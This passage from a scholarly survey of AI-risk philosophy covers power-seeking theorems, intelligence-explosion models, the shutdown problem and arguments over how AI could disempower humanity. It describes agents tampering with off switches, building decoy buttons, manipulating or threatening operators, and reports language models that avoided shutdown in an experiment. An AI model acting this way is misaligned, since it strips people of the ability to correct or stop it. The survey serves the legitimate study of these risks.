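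Most shuffles of a system's values favour avoiding shutdown, but Thorstad's last objection is that this shows the system was lucky to have safe values only if its training could easily have produced the shuffled values instead. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possibilities creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make crime more likely.

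This is the strongest of his objections, because it applies to any argument that counts possible goals. In his 2024 paper he makes the related complaint that theorems which assume almost nothing about designers can show at most that designers should use some judgement. Both points leave open how reliable training is. If developers cannot tell which values a system has learned, it might have learned dangerous ones, but the evidence for this would have to come from research on training.

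### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney thinks the idea of convergence on power contains "a non-trivial grain of truth", and he tries to state that truth without Turner's assumptions about rewards. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose values for outcomes are drawn at random. The distribution they are drawn from favours no outcome and rules out no pattern of values except complete indifference. He defines the agent's power as the range of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

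If one position allows an agent to bring about every lottery that another does, and more, then a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it, and will even accept some risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can usually get much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney treats resources such as money and energy the same way, though he concedes that they fit less closely.

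Real choices are rarely so clear, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Adapting his proof to four outcomes shows why. One position lets an agent rule out any outcome it likes and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. Consider two agents:

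| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Raising one outcome | Complete control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The figures are expected utilities. The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out an outcome, and the other agent prefers to make one more likely. Predicting which position a random agent will probably choose requires knowing which sort of agent is more common.

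The final column shows why power better predicts an agent's choices when near-total power is within reach. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty has every lottery available, so no agent in Tarsney's model would be better off with less power, whichever kind it prefers. Because expected utility changes gradually, almost complete control is almost as attractive as complete control. An AI with a good chance of getting that much control would therefore be more predictable than one that can only trade one limited advantage for another.

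Even here, whether an agent seeks power depends on what it could lose. If a failed attempt to gain complete control is worth 0, the agent that is hard to please will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is better than even, because it can already expect 1/2 by raising its favourite outcome. The agent that is easy to please already has all it wants, so it won't risk an attempt. Tarsney expects absolute or near-absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. He thinks the result may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power means giving up attractions such as a quiet private life.

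Power in Tarsney's sense also need not come at anyone else's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings and nobody has lost any. Agents that want different things and will not defer to one another are more likely to compete. Tarsney leaves the question of when such competition would arise to later work, and he offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He is unsure how hard alignment will be.

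### From seeking power to disempowering humanity

No theorem establishes catastrophic pursuit, but its defenders can still argue from misalignment. They argue that developers will deploy systems with the wrong goals and that these systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad agrees that training often goes slightly wrong. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned without threatening anyone. Misalignment supports catastrophic pursuit only if a system cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or cares so much about something else that this concern no longer restrains it.

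Thorstad doubts that either is likely in very capable systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, a language model he described as far from the best available, and it refused on moral grounds. He also argues that the standard examples of goals that generalise badly involve very simple systems, and that broad training should make such errors rarer and less severe.

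The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence. Describing the right action is easier than taking it during a long task, and a system that planned to deceive people would give the same answer, as Thorstad's remarks about deception imply. His point about wide training is better, though it supports predicting that errors will shrink without guaranteeing that they will shrink enough. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini warn that even a slight difference in motives might matter for an extremely capable system. This depends on what else the system values and whether anyone could correct it.

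Hendrycks argued that evolution might produce power-seeking without any of this reasoning about goals, if systems that protect and copy themselves outlast those that do not. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding is a good answer as long as people decide which systems to copy. But they grant that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral" and began to reproduce without human supervision. Their objection therefore works best while people are still in control, and it cannot show that they will stay in control.

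How much this should reassure people depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that catastrophic pursuit is a strong claim and needs an equally strong argument, especially when governments base policy on it. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Both can be right, since a claim can be far from proven and still probable enough to justify precautions. But showing that it is probable enough also takes evidence, which a theorem about randomly chosen goals does not provide.

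The claim that power is useful survives in a modest form, since none of these critics denies that some power would help with a wide range of goals. The claim that agents would pursue power holds for idealised agents in some kinds of choice, and it becomes more plausible for real ones as near-total power takes fewer resources and becomes easier to reach. Nobody has established or refuted the claim that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The best case for taking that claim seriously now rests on Carlsmith's premise that developers may be unable to give very capable systems safe goals, or to tell when they have failed.

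## The dispute over rapid self-improvement, 2022 to 2026

A power-seeking AI system could take power much more easily if its abilities outgrew everyone else's before anyone could respond. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would probably become superintelligent within minutes to years, though he did not rule out decades. Most philosophical critics had replied that machines would not reach the human level soon, or that it made no sense to speak of their general intelligence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad (2022) instead challenged the assumptions about growth in machine intelligence. He granted for the sake of argument that machines might come close to human intelligence, and asked why anyone should expect them to rapidly surpass it.

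### Bostrom's model

Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, points out that the equation is true by definition. Its predictions depend on what one assumes about the two quantities.

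At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve the system. Bostrom calls the point where the system begins to supply most of it "crossover". After that, any gain in intelligence also increases the effort going into the next improvement. The reading group's summary gives an example of how weak this effect is before crossover. If Google makes searching 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend half a per cent of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and Google's next improvement comes hardly any sooner.

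Now suppose a system supplies all the effort itself, starts with an intelligence of 1, and begins by improving at a rate of 10 per cent a year. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | After 2 years | After 9 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to it | 1.20 | 1.9 | 6 |
| rises with its square root | 1.21 | 2.1 | 12 |
| stays constant | 1.22 | 2.5 | 148 |
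| falls in inverse proportion to it | 1.25 | 10 | infinite after 10 years |

When recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, and the system improves by the same amount every year. When recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. In the blog post *Modeling Intelligence as a Project-Specific Factor of Production*, Hoffman derives the general rule that growth is slower than exponential whenever recalcitrance rises and hyperbolic when it falls as some power of intelligence. Under hyperbolic growth, intelligence passes every finite level before a fixed date.

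Bostrom illustrates the hyperbolic case with figures based on Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. He supposes that, with software advances included, a system's capacity has been doubling every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds more than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling. If the system matches the people's effort at crossover and they keep contributing at the old rate, then

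dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I),

where *I* is intelligence relative to its level at crossover, *t* is in months and the 1 in brackets stands for the people's effort. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Nobody expects the last part to happen. Defenders of such models think only that they might fit for a while, as exponential growth fits a colony of bacteria until it runs out of food.

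### How fast returns diminish

The same issue arises for Chalmers, who argues in steps from each machine to its successor. Ten steps of 10 per cent multiply ability by about 2.6, and fifty multiply it by about 117. But if each gain is half the last (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), ability never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level, however many steps there are.

Between these extremes, small differences in how quickly returns diminish have large effects. If each gain is 95 per cent as large as the one before, ability never rises above about seven times its starting level. If each is 99 per cent as large, the ceiling is about 17,000 times. Returns diminish in both cases, but only the second resembles an intelligence explosion. Critics therefore have to show that returns diminish quickly enough to prevent an explosion, and defenders have to show that they don't.

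### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

In the abstract of the working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad (2024) called them "undersupported", a weaker charge. He still wrote there that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control what happens to humanity. He thinks a claim this strong starts out improbable and needs strong evidence to support it. Past growth is not enough evidence, because rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

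Bostrom has more to prove than Chalmers about the speed of self-improvement. Something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow about a thousandfold. Thorstad considers this too slow for the explosion most writers imagine, but it would be fast enough for Chalmers, who allowed decades for the step to superintelligence.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, and replacing human researchers with machines would not change that. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because the industry devoted far more labour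 and capital to it.

Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If engineers make nine tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Improving AI involves many such processes, including mining, building factories and generating power, and a single one that is hard to speed up can delay the rest. Physical limits are a further obstacle. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly produces heat that is hard to remove. Neither consideration establishes how capable machines could become before their progress slowed, but both count strongly against a takeoff lasting days.

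Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

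### His criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's main example for the proportionality thesis, Turing's design of a computer, is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It therefore cannot show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. If design ability is what matters, Turing's achievement suggests that his was far greater than average, not slightly greater as Chalmers had supposed. Both objections succeed against the example, but the thesis could still be true.

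Thorstad finds five suggestions in *Superintelligence* for why recalcitrance might stay low. He accepts that engineers could improve a brain emulation after building the first one, give a machine more to read, or run it on more hardware, but he sees no reason why these steps should make a machine superintelligent. He notes that a machine could absorb the entire Library of Congress, but that humanity already has it. The discussion of *Superintelligence 6* adds that developers would probably have used these easy sources of improvement on the way to the human level. Language models support this point, since their developers trained them on vast amounts of text long before anyone agreed that they matched people.

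Bostrom's two remaining suggestions are that a single insight might produce superintelligence, and that a machine might improve abruptly once general reasoning became its main strength. Thorstad calls these restatements of the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. That seems fair, because Bostrom shows that such leaps are conceivable but gives little reason to expect one.

Thorstad also accuses Bostrom of misreading Moore's law, since the effort behind it was not constant. According to Hoffman, Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the industry was putting in more and more resources. Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising. This is a mistake, because recalcitrance, by the definition he has just given, is the effort needed for one more *unit*, and the eighteenfold rise was in the effort needed for one more *doubling*. With a doubling every two years, the last doubling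 of the period added about a million times as many transistors as the first, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of tens of thousands.

Bostrom's hyperbolic curve requires only that recalcitrance fall as intelligence rises, so the history of chips would support it if intelligence rose in step with transistor counts. Thorstad denies that intelligence rises this way, and his case against Bostrom's use of Moore's law now depends mostly on that denial.

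### Replies

Like Thorstad, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini want more evidence, but they find the proportionality thesis "less outlandish than it may at first seem". The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence, as Chalmers had said. It may also work indirectly, since a system that is 10 per cent more intelligent might give human engineers ideas for improving a different system, one better at designing AI. That improvement might take years of trial and error.

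This makes the thesis easier to believe but less alarming. If each 10 per cent step took a year, machines would be about eleven times as capable after 25 years. That might fit Chalmers's timetable, but it would give rival developers and governments plenty of time to react, and Bostrom's argument for a single dominant system depends on their having very little.

A stronger reply concerns the fishing example. The fish get harder to catch, but the number of people fishing may rise faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model from economics that makes this precise. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

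dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β is above zero and represents ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, *C*, then *L* = *C* × *A*, and

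dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, for example, progress accelerates even though each new idea is harder to find than the last. If β is 0.8 instead, growth is slower than exponential. Thorstad observes that many models of the singularity include diminishing research productivity, and he treats this as a concession. He is right that it is one, but his conclusion does not follow, because growth in these models can still be explosive.

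His point about bottlenecks is a better objection to this model. Researchers need experiments as well as labour, and a million extra AI researchers may achieve little if they must wait for the same computers. Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. A very large number of systems as able as a human researcher might be dangerous, but Good and Chalmers were describing systems far more intelligent than any human.

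The paper *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis by dividing it into a weak and a strong version. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and faces less serious objections. The paper also uses empirical evidence about progress in machine learning to defend strong growth assumptions. Ord's example shows why a weaker claim might be enough to cause concern. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, there would be no explosion, but society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

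Thorstad recognises that some arguments for existential risk, including Carlsmith's, do not rely on the singularity hypothesis. He thinks their proponents must then explain how less powerful systems, emerging slowly enough for people to notice, could permanently disempower humanity, and why anyone should act now rather than leave the problem to better-informed successors. The first question is hard for Carlsmith to answer. Whether to act now depends more on how soon capable systems will arrive than on how fast they will improve afterwards.

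### Whether intelligence has a scale

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini raise a difficulty for both sides. "Proportionate" makes sense only for quantities that can be multiplied, such as weight, where 20 kilograms is twice 10. If levels of intelligence can only be ranked, like places in a race, it makes no sense to say that one system is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, and the proportionality thesis has no meaning. Replacing intelligence with some other self-amplifying ability, as Chalmers suggested, avoids the problem only if that ability has a suitable scale.

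Thorstad's evidence from games has the same weakness. Researchers rate chess programs with Elo scores, which are logarithms of a player's strength. Ord explains that steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because every gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. So whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used, and Thorstad gives no reason to prefer Elo.

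The choice of scale matters less for the most extreme claim, which is that growth will be hyperbolic. If a quantity becomes infinite by some date, its logarithm does too, so hyperbolic growth would show up on either scale. But exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. The measurement problem is therefore more serious for Chalmers's modest thesis than for Bostrom's more extreme curve.

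An infinite value on some scales can still be misleading. If engineers measure a system by how long it works, on average, between mistakes, an infinite figure means only that its accuracy has reached 100 per cent. Ord thinks the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, are somewhat similar. They measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, and they have grown exponentially or faster in recent years. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

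### Evidence from AI research

Researchers have used AI to find better methods for training neural networks and more efficient ways to multiply matrices, to write code for new AI systems, and to run experiments on them. These examples show that a feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is. The AI company Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. That same month, Cunningham and others judged that the feedback loops were strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

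Both findings are evidence against the idea that an intelligence explosion was already under way. But a 50 per cent speed-up would fall below Anthropic's threshold and could still matter if it compounded. Anthropic was also assessing its own model, and nobody can directly observe how fast the company's research would have gone without AI. Most importantly, Bostrom's model predicts a weak feedback loop before crossover, so these findings cannot distinguish his view from Thorstad's.

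Ord's more general reason for caution is that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows what kind of curve the growth follows. After two years, the four systems in the table of recalcitrance above have reached between 1.20 and 1.25. No existing test of AI ability could reliably tell them apart, even though one is heading for 6 and another for infinity.

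Ord recommends also tracking what he calls the generation time, which is how long each round of self-improvement takes. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If there is a minimum time for each round, growth can be faster than exponential for a while but cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because training a model or building a chip factory cannot become instantaneous. He finds it plausible that AI research would speed up as machines took over, settle into exponential growth at a faster rate than before, and eventually level off.

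Generation times can be measured without settling what intelligence is, and Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report them. If each round took at least a month and brought a gain of 10 per cent, a 117-fold improvement would take more than four years. With rounds that long, Bostrom's takeoff of minutes or days would require a far larger gain from each round.

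## Decision theory and the problem of shutting a system down, 2023 to 2026

Someone who accepts that an AI system might seek power can still reply that people would switch it off. The reply works for MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it. It is less convincing for a system that has this information and can disable its off switch, copy itself to other computers or talk its operators out of using the switch. For systems like that, the reply assumes that people can build a useful agent that lets them shut it down. Several philosophers used decision theory, the study of how agents choose, to examine this assumption in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*.

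### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that always did what people wanted would meet this description, but nobody may manage to build one. Thornley therefore asks what less perfect agents would do, and proves three theorems. Roughly, they are:

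1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
2. An agent with enough preferences to be useful will often have a preference about the button.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes make sacrifices now to prevent or cause a later shutdown.

The theorems rest on conditions that each look harmless:

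| Condition | What it requires | Why it looks harmless | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | A preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | Adding juice to the menu should not make a tea drinker order coffee | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Without it, preferences can run in a circle | 1, 2, 3 |
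| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do next and judges its present actions accordingly | An agent that could not think one step ahead would be little use | 1 |
| Better Chances | An agent that prefers A to B prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B | Sensible action under uncertainty seems to need at least this | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If A and B are equally good, it does not matter which is more likely | Nobody cares which of two equally good prizes is likelier | 1 |
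| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it tampered with the button | Most goals have nothing to do with buttons | 1 |
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equal | An agent has to choose somehow | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | The agent cares only about how well it does at each moment and when shutdown comes | Little else seems relevant to achieving a goal | 3 |

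The theorem about having preferences is the least obvious. Suppose people build an agent to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. It can find between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, which makes 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore be tied with at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairings. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to want the shutdown button pressed or left alone.

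The theorem about patience implies that an agent may tamper even if it loses something by doing so. A reasonably patient agent would give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. If it does not care about staying on for an extra step in which it finds nothing, it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101.

Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the obvious remedy, training the agent to dislike tampering with the button, had worked, because an agent punished for blocking the button might still build a decoy button, hide its bad behaviour or persuade someone else to interfere. Even a general dislike of tampering might be outweighed by an unusually good opportunity.

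### Incomplete preferences

People can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up Completeness. In his example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they had valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, they would have preferred mint with chips to pistachio.

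Thornley wants agents to have preferences between possible "lives" with the same running time but none between lives with different running times, however good or bad one of them became. He calls this "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, and defines having no preference as choosing at random.

Such an agent might seem likely to toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so resisting only changes the odds. A customer who does not mind which flavour a spinning wheel picks will not pay a dollar to bias the wheel, and a POST agent will not pay to change the odds of a longer life. In his example, the agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting costs it one:

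| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length of life, finds that allowing shutdown is better for both lengths (1 against 0, and 3 against 2), and allows it. Because this works even though the agent's goal is bad, Thornley offers the proposal as a further defence in case other attempts to make the agent safe fail.

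The proof does not cover cases where the agent gives up nothing by resisting shutdown. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. Incomplete preferences also raise the concern behind the coherence argument, that someone could exploit the agent through a series of trades. He replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

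The proposal may make agents less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this a "safety tax". He describes a simple computer game in which an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent learns to press the button to collect more coins, but one trained to be neutral about the game's length presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

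Thornley's agents can still make long-term investments. An agent that valued a dollar equally in short and long lives would pass up $1 at the first step for $3 at the second. But because it ignores how likely each length of life is, it would do the same even if it were 99 per cent likely to shut down before the $3 arrived. Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

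### Agents that want to shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making AI safer by building agents whose only final goal is their own shutdown. People would put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and promise the agent access in return for completing tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would break the lock and switch itself off, so the goal would act as a tripwire.

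Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and designers could reward an agent in training whenever it pressed the shutdown button. Giving an agent the goal of shutting down also reduces the problem illustrated by Bostrom's machine, which keeps inspecting its 32 paperclips to check that it has succeeded. While the agent is still thinking, it can be certain that it has not shut down yet, and once it has shut down, it cannot keep checking.

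The main objection to giving an AI agent the goal of being shut down, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. If it can't easily shut itself down, the quickest way to make its operators press the button might be to threaten them or cause a disaster. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is not so serious. They consider an agent that plans to disempower humanity before trying to shut down, because a shutdown attempt might fail. They argue that fighting people would put the agent's goal at risk, and that a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. People who noticed a takeover attempt could also let the agent shut down at once.

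This is an advantage over a paperclip maker, which people could not satisfy so easily. But letting the agent shut down whenever it makes a threat would teach its successors, if they learned of it, that threats work. The answer also doesn't help much if the first sign of trouble is the disaster. Goldstein and Robinson admit that training might produce an unintended goal, such as shutting down as many times as possible. That goal would give the agent a reason to make sure people kept turning it back on.

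### The off-switch game

An older proposal, from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Stuart Russell, relied on uncertainty. It describes a robot that is designed to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human judges perfectly, deferring is never worse in expectation than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot's information leaves open whether the action is good or bad.

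Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the human judges perfectly, deferring to them is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because they would block the action whenever it was bad.

Now suppose the judge is right only 80 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

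0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8,

which is less than 7, so the robot acts without asking. In this example the judge has to be right about 82 per cent of the time for deferring to be worthwhile. If the robot were 99 per cent confident that the action was good, the judge would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, makes this argument with a robot that is considering booking a hotel for Alice and is 90 per cent sure that she would like it. With his figures, the robot stops deferring to her once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent. An answer could mislead because Alice is lying or deceiving herself, or because the robot mishears her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had already worked out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human irrationality. Neth showed how little error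 it takes to remove the guarantee that the robot will defer.

He also distinguishes deferring to a judge from learning from one. In the example where the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, a rejection lowers the chance that the action is good from 90 to about 69 per cent, and acting is still worth slightly more than doing nothing. A robot free to decide for itself after hearing the judge would lose nothing by listening, but it would act whatever the judge said.

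Neth accepts that ignoring an unreliable judge can be reasonable for a robot that starts with sensible opinions about what people want. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly, and giving the robot the right initial opinions about them is presumably just as hard.

As well as perfect access to human preferences, the guarantee requires that the robot maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule of probability theory. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information. The proof does not hold for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, because they may avoid information that could mislead them. It also fails for an agent that thinks it might update incorrectly. Exact updating takes so much computation that a real machine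 would probably have to approximate it, and a sophisticated machine would know this about itself.

Neth concludes that attempts to prove AI safe face a dilemma. Strong assumptions lead to interesting guarantees but may not be true of real systems, while weak ones cover more systems but prove little. He does not rule out assumptions that are both strong enough and realistic. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) continues the search for such assumptions by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a human.

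### Moral rules

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that being moral and being safe are different things, so an agent with good morals might still need an off switch. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few unbothered researchers is immoral but safe. A machine could also follow a respectable moral theory and be very dangerous. This could be true even of deontology, the family of moral theories that judge acts by rules and duties, which looks like a promising choice because many versions include strong rules against harming people.

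A strict rule against exposing anyone to serious harm without consent seems to imply antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, since nobody consents to being born. A powerful machine that enforced the rule could end the human race without killing anyone. A rule against coercion might stop it, but then people's safety would depend on how the machine ranked its rules.

D'Alessandro adds that people could not be very sure that a machine was moral. They would have to choose the right rules and train the machine to follow them, and it would have to apply them correctly and approximate them well when it could not apply them exactly. If each of these four steps independently had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeeded would be only 66 per cent. So if a machine offered a moral justification for human extinction, people would have at least as much reason to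 doubt its morals as their own.

D'Alessandro thinks safety should come first when the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because extinction is irreversible. He also cites Bernard Williams, who thought people would be right to resist even wise and benevolent aliens who had concluded that the universe would be better without humans. D'Alessandro does not claim that safety always outweighs morality, or that no moral rules could make a machine safe, but his argument is a reason to want an off switch that works even on a machine with admirable principles.

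### From theorems to real systems

Thorstad argues that none of this shows it would be hard to shut down a system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. In Thornley's theorem about tampering, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to, and an agent might similarly prefer to keep running but stop on request. An urgent request is also evidence that something is badly wrong, and an agent that cared about people would not be indifferent to disobeying them.

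This is a fair objection to using the theorem as a prediction, but it depends on the agent caring about people at least a little. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if training has failed to make the agent care. The objection also relies on the agent treating a request to shut down as evidence of danger, as in the off-switch game. An agent that was confident enough in its own plan might instead decide that the people asking were mistaken.

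Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals also applies to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that would have performed perfectly in training. Thorstad adds that modern systems learn general ideas such as theft and usually apply them to new cases. This makes the assumption implausible, but it doesn't show how well systems would generalise about shutdown.

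The theorems prove that certain combinations of properties are impossible, so designers who want a guarantee know which conditions to examine. They do not give the probability that a particular system has the properties that lead it to resist shutdown. Estimating that probability requires experiments. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the figure to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply.

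Confusion about the instructions may therefore explain much of the resistance. But shutdown would only have stopped those models from finishing maths problems, and the experiment does not test what a more capable system would do if shutdown threatened a goal it valued highly.

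## Arguments that start from survival or from gradual harm, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 critics had challenged almost every step of the older argument, doubting that AI would improve itself rapidly, that it would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and that people would be unable to shut it down. Defenders could answer each doubt, but opponents could always reply that the whole story was speculative. Some philosophers therefore argued for the risk in other ways. In "AI Survival Stories", Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne asked how humanity would survive powerful AI, and argued that the answers are speculative too. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that smaller harms could build up to a catastrophe without a superintelligence taking over.

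### Four ways to survive

The argument in "AI Survival Stories" has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

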